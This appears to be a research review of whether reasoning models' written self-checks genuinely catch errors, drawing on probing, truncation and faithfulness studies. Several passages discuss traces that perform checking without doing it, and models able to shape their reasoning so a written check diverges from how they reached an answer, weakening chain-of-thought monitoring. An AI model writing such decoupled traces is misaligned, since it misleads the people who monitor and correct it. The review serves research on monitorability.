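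Ivan Phan, an independent researcher, argues in *The Verification Theatre* (2026) that AI companies advertise models that check their own work, while independent tests have not found a self-checking ability distinct from what cheaper alternatives provide. Phan uses "verification theatre" for output that looks like verification but comes from a system without the conditions that make verification reliable. The essay compares this with Power's account of ritual audits and draws on auditing standards, which require auditors to be independent and competent, base their opinions on evidence, and leave a record that others can examine later.

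Phan distinguishes external verification, in which a separate source such as a test program or a human expert gives the verdict, from internal verification, in which the model relies on what it has learned. Phan thinks a second pass by the same model isn't independent, because it shares the weaknesses of the first. Jin and colleagues' finding that models favor their own errors supports this. Phan also argues from information theory that each step in a closed chain can only process what the previous step retained, so real verification has to bring in information from elsewhere.

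That argument is strong when the model lacks a fact, as in the chemistry experiment, but weaker when the model has made a slip. A model can correct 17 × 4 = 58 by recalculating, without any new information. Much of Phan's evidence also concerns other failures. For instance, one figure is the rate at which a model falsely reported completing impossible programming tasks, which doesn't measure whether its checks catch errors. Phan's conditions concern the system that produces a check, whereas the two-link definition concerns what the check does. A check that reliably caught slips would count as working under that definition even if the model met none of Phan's conditions.

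### How far the analogy holds

The two-link definition refers only to results, verdicts and answers, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with organizations. The comparison adds the explanation that checks become empty because some audience rewards the form of checking and can't see the substance.

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against reading human purposes into traces. They argue that a person who says "aha" reports a sudden change of mind, but a model that produces the word differs on its next pass only by having one more token in its context. Their warning also applies to "ceremonial" if the word implies a motive, since models have no known wish for legitimacy. But the claim that nothing inside the model corresponds to words like "aha" may go too far. Boppana and colleagues found that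 backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where their probes also showed large shifts in the model's expected answer, though not consistently at the same step.

The sociological theory doesn't require a motive, since some of the gaps that Crilly and colleagues found were unplanned. Training could create a similar gap just by making rewarded text more probable.

A larger difference is that a trace is both the procedure and part of the work. An inspector's report doesn't teach the pupils, but the words of a self-check become input to everything the model computes afterward. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "decoupling" differently, to mean producing text without the human activity that used to lie behind it, but it draws a distinction that is useful here. A rule that judges must give written reasons can provide evidence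 that they deliberated, or it can make them deliberate. A written check might likewise give a reader evidence of checking, or it might be how the model does the checking. A check that helps only through the extra computation is ceremonial but still useful.

It is also unclear who or what the audience for a ceremonial check would be. One candidate is the training signal, but the program that graded R1-Zero scored only answers and format, so it could not reward a check for being convincing. The other is the human reader, whose opinion affects the model only if developers use it in training or to choose training examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of this rewards the appearance of checking.

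An experiment could show that the analogy is wrong. Developers would train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same reward for correct answers. For one copy, they would add a reward for traces that looked careful to a grader who couldn't test the checks. If the analogy is right, that copy should produce more ceremonial checks, especially on problems whose answers are hard to verify. If both copies produced them equally often, the presence of an audience would not explain them, and imitation of human writing would be a more likely explanation. The analogy would also fail if models nearly always caught and repaired their own wrong results, because there would then be no gap to explain between following the procedure of checking and doing the work.

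## How often do self-checks change the answer?

Once a reasoning model has written down an answer, its later checks rarely change it. Kang and colleagues compared successive answers within the reasoning traces of eight models and found that the answer stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time. Checks of single steps, which often come before any answer exists, seem to have more effect, but most counts leave them out.

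### Counting candidate answers

The eight models have between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. They worked on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench, and Math500 (on which the best models score above 95 percent). Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the researchers ran each model 32 times on every AIME problem. They collected 3,427 traces per model in total.

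Another language model then read each trace line by line and marked every line that stated an answer, or a value one trivial step away from it. A program graded these candidate answers. Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and they distinguish five outcomes:

- A right answer stays right.
- A wrong answer stays the same.
- A wrong answer becomes right.
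- A wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer.
- A right answer becomes wrong.

Confirmatory reflections, which leave the answer unchanged, were by far the most common kind for every model and problem set. Corrective reflections usually made up less than 2 percent of the total.

These percentages cover restatements as well as checks. The labeling instructions covered every line that presented an answer, even a repeated one. If a trace contains "So the answer is 369" and, a line later, "Therefore, 369", the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection even though it checks nothing. The confirmatory group also combines right answers that stayed right with wrong answers that stayed wrong, and only the wrong ones are missed errors.

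Models returned to their answers most often on easier problems, where they had least to correct. The largest model, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, stated a candidate answer 6.3 times per trace on Math500 and 3.7 times on the much harder 2024 AIME. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But all eight models wrote more text after the first answer on the 2024 AIME than on Math500, with R1 averaging 3,450 tokens on the AIME and 2,194 on Math500. The passages between answers were therefore much longer on the harder problems.

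The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens, depending on the model. It raised average accuracy over the five sets by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

### How many wrong answers did the models repair?

Kang and colleagues report accuracy for first and final answers, which also lets us calculate the net share of wrong first answers that the models corrected. This share is a better measure of the models' checks than the gain in points. Over all five problem sets, it ranged from 7 to 19 percent among the models. It varied far more between problem sets, as the averages for the eight models show.

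| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |

On Math500, the share of wrong answers that models corrected ranged from 29 percent for the weakest model to 67 percent for the best two. On the 2024 AIME, no model corrected more than 9 percent, and one small model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

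Errors on easy problems may be easier to fix. A model that knows how to solve a problem can find a slip by rechecking its work, but one that has misunderstood the problem may repeat the misunderstanding.

Some of the repairs may also change only the form of the answer. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, while answers in Math500 and Olympiad Bench can be fractions, roots or algebraic expressions. On those two datasets, the grading program might reject a first candidate that has the right value in the wrong form, and a later restatement in the expected form would count as a correction.

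Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, did after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. R1's checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks fixed none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the steps in the traces into 17 kinds, using a language model for most of the labeling. Steps that looked back over earlier work mostly reviewed it for errors, and steps that identified the cause of an error were much rarer. In one case, R1 had calculated a triangle's area as 81, but the problem gave the area of one part of the triangle as 288. R1 traced the conflict to coordinates it had taken from the code for the accompanying drawing, which used a different scale, and started again. More often, the model repeated its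 earlier reasoning and reached the same answer.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the wrong answer and added instructions and examples that asked the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 right, which shows that they were able to fix many of the errors. But every answer in the experiment was wrong, and asking for the cause of an error implies that there is one. The researchers did not report how the same instructions would affect right answers.

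R1 and QwQ date from the first months of 2025, and newer models may check better. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on a more recent model, MiniMax-M2. Unlike in R1, steps that reviewed earlier work were more common in traces with right answers. Steps that explained an error were still rare.

### Stopping a model at its first answer

If later checks do so little, a model could stop as soon as it has an answer. Kang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. They used a small second model to end the trace at the first candidate answer, and Qwen3-8B then wrote its final answer. This cut token use by 29.9 percent and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

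They then added another small model, which predicted from the question alone whether more reflection might help. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This version used 24.5 percent fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7 to 81.8 percent. That drop means about a fifth more wrong answers, so the text after the first answer was somewhat useful, though inefficient.

In Qwen3-8B's full traces on Olympiad Bench, 72.7 percent of first candidates and 80.3 percent of final answers were right. When the simpler version ended the trace at the first candidate, accuracy was 76.9 percent, so about half of the apparent improvement occurred without the later checks. The model may have put a right value into the required form when it wrote the final answer, or the watching model may have missed some first candidates and let the trace run on.

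On the 2024 AIME, by contrast, stopping early lowered the score by 4.2 points, although the later reflections in the full traces had added only 0.4. The watching model may have misclassified some intermediate results as final answers and ended those traces too soon. The drop in score is therefore only a rough measure of how much the checks helped.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models score higher when trained on traces with a lot of reflection than on traces with little, which is puzzling if reflection seldom corrects an error. To find the source of this gain, Kang and colleagues collected traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in a correct answer and in which that answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, each cut at a different one of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write its final answer from there.

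The researchers then trained two chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the different versions. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered 3,405 problems, while the set with the shortest covered 6,754.

Models trained on the longest versions of Qwen3-8B's traces were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflections for 0.3, although the models trained on the longest traces wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. With R1's traces, first answers contributed 2.65 points and reflections 1.15.

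Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it with new problems. They did not test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. After this training, first answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller of two models and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

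A further experiment tested whether models could be taught correction directly. It used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer, and varied the proportion of corrective traces in the training data from none to all. The proportion made no clear difference, so examples of successful correction evidently did not teach these models to correct themselves. When a candidate answer was wrong, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent in every case, and each chat model's accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points.

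### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied something rarer than a check, which they call a reasoning shift. A trace contains a shift if it has a cue such as "wait" or "hold on" and then a real change of plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the labeling. A check that merely confirms a result does not count, and the instructions for the people who validated the labels also excluded small arithmetic fixes such as "No, 17 × 4 is 68."

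The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and collected more than a million traces at successive stages of training. The tasks were Math500 problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to let one car out. About 6.3 percent of the traces contained a shift.

Shifts were usually associated with lower accuracy. For the smallest model, which produced most of the traces, 2.6 percent of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.4 percent of those without one.

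Most of this contrast comes from mixing the three tasks. The model solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles, but it shifted in 14 percent of its attempts at them, and more than four-fifths of all its traces with shifts came from these puzzles. The comparison is therefore largely between puzzles the model could not solve and problems it sometimes solved.

On the mathematics problems, 14.4 percent of the traces with a shift were right, compared with 32.7 percent of those without. The gap of about 18 points shrank to 8 when the researchers used regression to compare traces on the same problem. More than half of the gap therefore reflected problem difficulty, because the model was more likely to change its approach on problems it would have failed anyway. On the crosswords, traces with a shift were right about twice as often as the others, but the difference between traces on the same clue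 was only 3 points and could have been due to chance.

Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because two attempts at the same problem can go differently, and a model has more reason to change course in the attempt that is going badly. Measuring the effect of a shift would require taking a trace at the point where the shift begins and comparing what happens with and without it, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not do. They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their data fit the idea of a symptom, but a model could change course because its reasoning is going badly and still benefit from doing so.

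They also looked for events closer to the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training. An event counted only if all earlier versions of the model had failed the problem, shifts had been rare in those versions, and traces with a shift did better than average in the current one. Fewer than 2 percent of samples met these conditions. Shifts also did not become more helpful as training went on.

The traces in this study were short. The prompt for the mathematics problems limited the model to 750 tokens, while the later version of R1 that Kang and colleagues tested used 2,241 tokens on average to reach its first answer to the same problems. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran R1, which got only about half of these problems right in their setup, compared with 95 percent for the first answers of Kang and colleagues' version. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that have room to check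 their work at length.

### A prompted second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro expected that shifts might help when a model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Even in the most uncertain fifth of the traces, the model's own shifts did not reliably help.

Changes of approach worked better when the researchers prompted them. They ran the smallest model a second time on each problem, adding the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent across all samples, a gain of 8.4 points. In a slightly larger set of runs, the gain was 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 for the rest.

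The result did not carry over to every model or task. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 6 points on the mathematics problems, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 4. On the crosswords, the smallest model gained less than half a point.

The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, so the second attempt was clearly better than the first. But the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and it corrected 23 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 23 percent of the right ones. The researchers take the result as evidence that the answers did not just change at random, but these figures provide no evidence that the model could tell which of its first answers were wrong. Other research on prompted second attempts includes better-controlled tests.

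### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues start counting at the first candidate answer, so their method misses any earlier check. It would treat the invented trace about the hall as a right first answer followed by a confirmation, and would leave out the early correction of 17 × 4 that made the answer right.

In the training results, too, the accuracy of first answers reflects any checks made earlier in the trace, so models with better first answers may have become better at catching mistakes as they worked. If so, they did it without writing much more, because the text before the first answer was about the same length across the training sets.

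Lee and colleagues did count the earlier checks, which outnumbered checks of a final answer by about three to one. They then looked at the local checks in which the model explicitly corrected an earlier step. The original steps were right 64 percent of the time, and their replacements 84 percent. Only 5 percent of the original steps contributed to a right final answer, compared with 20 percent of the replacements.

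These corrections cut the share of wrong steps from 36 to 16 percent. Lee and colleagues' figure can't be compared directly with the repair rates for first answers, most of which are much worse, because it covers only steps that the model tried to correct, while the repair rates also count errors that it never detected. They also don't report what proportion of local checks led to a correction.

Another odd result is that 64 percent of the steps the model replaced were graded as right. Some of these replacements may have been needless. Others may have been justified, because the grader, another language model, checked each step only against the earlier steps it drew on. If the model misread the question and then reasoned correctly from its misreading, the grader could mark that reasoning as right even though the model had good reason to replace it. The claim that the replacements contributed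 to the answer also relies on a language model, which identified links between steps from the text. Lee and colleagues compared such links with a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the network, and the two did not match well.

The remarks that models make about their own steps also carry some information. In the three reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 78 percent of the steps that drew a positive remark, such as "Looks good," were right, compared with 66 percent for uncertain remarks and 46 percent for negative ones. A model's verdict thus depends partly on whether the step is right, as it must in a working check. But the verdicts are unreliable, since more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong and nearly half of the criticized ones were right.

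About 80 percent of the wrong steps in these traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned the line of reasoning they belonged to. Only 14 percent led to a wrong answer. A check may have prompted the model to abandon some of these lines, but in other cases the model may have tried several approaches and used the one that worked.

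## Has the model settled on its answer before it finishes writing?

On easy questions that mostly test recall, researchers can often read a model's final answer from its activations before the trace gives any sign of it. On hard questions that take several steps, the answer usually becomes readable only gradually, as the model writes. Counting the candidate answers in a trace doesn't reveal this difference because the count starts at the first answer in the text.

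### Three ways to date an answer

Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models with public weights, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options. Most came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used test that covers 57 subjects, and 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut.

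They mainly used probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations. An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, was right only 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers infer that the model doesn't represent its expected answer at every token, so they used an attention probe, which learns which tokens in the trace so far are most informative and combines their activations. The best attention probe for R1 predicted the final answer correctly 88 percent of the time on new MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in the trace.

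They also used early answering, in which they closed the reasoning section at the cut, began the answer for the model, and recorded the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D.

For comparison, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text before the cut. They instructed this monitor not to solve the question itself, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favor an answer. A trace is more performative the further the monitor lags behind the probe and early answering.

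### Recall questions and multi-step questions

On MMLU, the probe and early answering predicted both models' final answers well from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

The researchers compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace, and called the difference between the two slopes the performativity rate. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85 to 95 percent from the start to the end of a trace, while the monitor's rises from 45 to 95 percent, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the performativity rate is 0.40.

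| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Early answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 means that the monitor had much more catching up to do than the probe, not that 41.7 percent of the text is performative. A rate near zero means that the answer the probe could read and the written evidence for it developed at about the same pace, as they did for R1 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions was still about half its rate on MMLU.

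On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90 percent probability to R1's eventual answer before R1 wrote its first word of reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate did not change.

The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. R1 usually answers MMLU questions correctly, so a probe that picks up any trace of the correct option in the activations will usually predict R1's choice. The monitor was told not to use its own knowledge to answer, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A knowledgeable reader allowed to guess would probably have predicted many of the answers sooner. But the monitor had the same instructions on GPQA-Diamond, so they don't easily explain why the gap nearly disappeared there.

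Weak probes might explain the contrast between easy and hard questions, because the researchers trained them only on MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes' average accuracy fell to 68 percent for R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS, so they may have missed some answers that were already present. However, early answering needs no training and gave almost the same rate for R1, which makes the contrast the best-supported result in the study.

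Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. In the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, it was high almost immediately. A large model may recall answers that a small model has to work out. The smaller models also differ from R1 in architecture and training, so size may not be the only cause.

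### Expressions of doubt

If reasoning models wrote "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" purely out of habit, these remarks should be as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it is unsure. Boppana and colleagues tested this on R1's MMLU traces. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher from start to finish. These traces had 2.0 passages of backtracking, sudden realization or reconsideration per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

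The difference is evidence that expressions of doubt carry some information about the model's state. The study's abstract overstates the difference by saying that such passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The confident traces had nearly half as many such passages per step as the others. Most were reconsiderations, and the probe's reading never fell below 90 percent while R1 wrote them.

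The result also doesn't show that doubts help. A hard question could both lower the probe's confidence and lead to more doubts, even if the doubts had no effect. The monitor that did the labeling was also told to flag only real changes of course, so it would have skipped many routine checks like "Let me verify. Yes, that works", which are the passages most likely to be ceremonial.

Timing could help show whether a written "wait" prompts the model to change its mind or reports a change that has already happened. The probe's reading should move after the remark in the first case and before it in the second. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability and compared them with the doubts in the surrounding ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, which fits the second possibility.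 The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the evidence pointed in both directions, and the results varied considerably with the size of the jump and the number of steps. The researchers conclude that no simple rule connects the jumps with the written doubts.

In one case, the probe's reading did change along with the text. R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first reasoned as if the code were in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1's reasoning took the version into account and its answer changed, as did the probe's reading, so the early answer was still open to correction even though it had looked nearly certain.

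### Ending the trace when the probe is confident

If the rest of the trace does nothing once a probe can read the answer, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues ended R1's traces when the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU with a 95 percent threshold, and half of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond with an 80 percent threshold. Both kept 97 percent of the original performance. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

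These savings are much larger than those Kang and colleagues achieved by stopping a model at its first written answer, because a probe can end the trace before any answer appears. But the loss in accuracy is not trivial. If a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right keeps 97 percent of its performance, it gets about 87 right, so its wrong answers rise from 10 to about 13. Some of the extra errors may come from inaccurate probe readings. Others may be cases like the Python question, in which the rest of the trace would have corrected the answer.

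### Alignment step by step

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles, planning and science. They used the logit lens instead of training a probe. A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the model had to produce a token from what it had computed so far.

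After each step of a trace, the researchers checked whether the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. Alignment is the share of steps at which both checks had the same result, and it averaged 61.9 percent. Averaged over the nine models, alignment was 78 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 27 percent on ProsQA, in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories.

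Both questions concern only the correct answer, which makes the measure hard to interpret when a model is wrong. If a model settles on a wrong option at once and then writes 20 steps that appear to weigh it up, the correct answer is absent from both the activations and the text throughout, so the trace counts as perfectly aligned. This problem may affect real results. Llama 3.1 8B had an alignment of 78 percent on GPQA-Diamond, but in a separate test it got none of 40 such questions right on its first pass.

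The measure may also be sensitive to the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had alignments of 90, 19 and 90 percent. It is hard to see why only the 14-billion-parameter model would form its answers at such a different time. Because the researchers searched the text for the answer, a trace that only mentioned the correct option in a list could count as having reached it.

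Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0 percent of 168,302 detections, is the "confabulated" step, which they describe as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer. Their formal rule is looser and requires only that the activations and the text disagree and that the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02 during the step. A step therefore also qualifies if the text has mentioned the correct answer while the model's probability for it stays low. The researchers estimate that 85 percent of confabulated steps occur in traces where the activations did not reach the answer at least two steps ahead of the text, so the 58 percent figure can't be read as the share of mismatches that follow an early commitment.

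Training a model to write long traces did not consistently make such steps more common. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent, but the share at which activations and text strongly disagreed rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent.

### Are the unchanged steps checks?

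Some of the steps that Li and colleagues call confabulated look like self-checks. In one ProsQA trace, the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model went on for more than 30 steps, writing text such as "Let me verify by tracing the path." Each step changed the probability by less than 0.01.

Li and colleagues argue that such steps are empty because the model's leading answer never changed during any of the 1,704 they examined. That stability results largely from how they chose the steps. The answers were also correct, with an average probability of 0.85, so even a perfect check would not have changed them.

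Two experiments provide stronger evidence, because they change the trace instead of just observing it. Both use traces in which the confabulated step was the only type of mismatch. In the first, the researchers cut 2,088 traces at such a step and made the model answer. They compared the result with cuts one or two steps away and with cuts at a random step. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than at the nearby cuts and 7.8 points higher than at the random ones. The advantage over nearby cuts varied by task:

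| Problems | Traces | Difference from a nearby cut, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 161 | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. Li and colleagues conclude that the later text is padding on tasks with simple answers, but that cutting it may remove useful work on tasks that require more computation.

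The choice of where to cut favors the paper's conclusion. In each trace, the paper uses the confabulated step at which the model gave the correct answer its highest probability. A cut there will tend to produce more right answers than a cut elsewhere, whatever the step contains. The experiment also compares cuts only with each other, not with the finished trace, so it doesn't measure how much the remaining text would have added.

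The second experiment kept the whole trace but replaced the text of one step with text of the same length from a different problem. When the researchers replaced a confabulated step, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When they replaced a nearby or a random step, it fell by about 2 points. On average, then, the answer did not depend on the text of the confabulated steps. But the effect varied by task. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on the task of tracking shuffled objects.

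This is good evidence that models can do without these steps once they favor the right answer. Neither experiment tested the steps on an error, so it is still unclear whether they would have caught a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues also tested an added check by appending "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and letting the model continue, using 40 problems from each set. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 27.5 to 77.5 percent on logical deduction and from 10 to 62.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, while Llama fell from 87.5 to 65 percent on PrOntoQA. They suggest that a second pass helps when the model is weakly committed to its answer and can do harm when it is strongly committed. The lowest starting scores are hard to interpret, since guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. Many of the first responses to GPQA-Diamond probably contained no usable answer, so the second pass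 may have finished the work instead of correcting it.

### What a readable answer can show

Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict which option a model would choose at the end, and the probes for R1 did better than chance while the model was still reading the question. The activations at that point might contain a decision, a first impression, or just a sign that one option is more familiar than the others. Any of these would help predict the final answer.

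The probe might also compute the answer from information in the activations that the model never combines. To rule this out, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This control is weak because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe trained on them would fail. Early answering is better evidence on this point because the model itself produces the answer, but it interrupts the model in a way that never happens in normal use. In two of the smaller models, early answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that the interruption led the model to produce a merely plausible answer.

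Later self-checks can matter even when a probe's predictions are accurate. The probes for R1 were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 percent confidence were right about 90 percent of the time. The other 10 percent were wrong, and if the model changed its mind in some of those cases, a self-check could have been useful there. An average over all traces gives these cases little weight.

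A probe can also make the opposite mistake and miss an answer the model has already settled on. On one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out an inequality that ended in "= 16", yet the logit lens gave the correct answer, 16, a probability of zero. In the next step, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16," and the probability rose to one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may detect that the model is about to write the answer but miss that it already has the solution. The method can also overlook an answer that takes several tokens, because it looks for only one.

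On ProsQA, the models got almost no problems right when they had to answer at once, but more than 94 percent right when they wrote a trace first. Yet the logit lens often showed the correct answer well before it appeared in the trace. Either most of the trace's benefit comes from its first steps, or the lens is detecting something early on that the model can't yet use as an answer.

One way to test whether a model uses an answer that can be read from its activations is to remove that answer. Li and colleagues identified the direction in the activations that corresponds to the correct answer's token and subtracted it. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this switched up to 55 percent of ProsQA answers between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, it never switched more than 10 percent. The 55 percent figure comes from only 20 problems, at the intervention strength that had the largest effect. Some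 of the strengths they tried reversed the component instead of only removing it. At these settings, the model sometimes wrote nothing but repeated fragments of the answer word, which suggests that the intervention damaged its ability to write the word as much as it affected its choice of answer.

Commitment is a stronger property than readability, because a committed answer should stay the same even if later text points to a different one. To test for commitment, researchers could restart a model many times from the same point and count how often it ends with the same answer, but Boppana and colleagues note that this can take too much compute for large models with long traces. Researchers can also test commitment by editing individual steps.

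### Models that need less writing

The line between recall and multi-step questions depends on the model, since a problem that takes one model many written steps may take a better model none. In its study of reasoning without a written trace, OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by the perplexity of the base model, and found that models with lower perplexity could do more without writing. The base model is the model before any training to chat or reason, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 8, for example, means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

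*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading developers to publish their figures. The blog post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Such a model can carry out a longer chain of dependent calculations before it writes anything.

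These findings concern what a model can do when it has to answer without a trace. They don't establish at what point a model settles on its answer when it is free to write a trace.

OpenAI also studied controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. A model with more control over its trace could more easily write a convincing check that has little to do with how it reached the answer. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

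## Does the answer depend on what the steps say?

A model's answer often depends on what its reasoning trace says, but how much varies with the task, the model and the sentence. Researchers measure this by deleting, altering or replacing steps and seeing whether the answer changes. If an edit introduces an error and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have either detected the error or not used the step.

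### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed four tests that many later experiments build on. They prompted a chat model with 175 billion parameters to think step by step about multiple-choice questions from eight sets. The chains of thought were short, averaging four sentences. The researchers edited them in four ways:

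- They used early answering after each sentence.
- They replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, let the model write the rest of the chain, and asked for its answer.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

The written steps changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The middle columns of the table show roughly how often the answer differed from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the steps or planted a mistake.

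| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake planted | Effect of writing steps on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Steps can influence an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, editing the steps changed the answer fairly often, but writing out steps raised accuracy by only one point.

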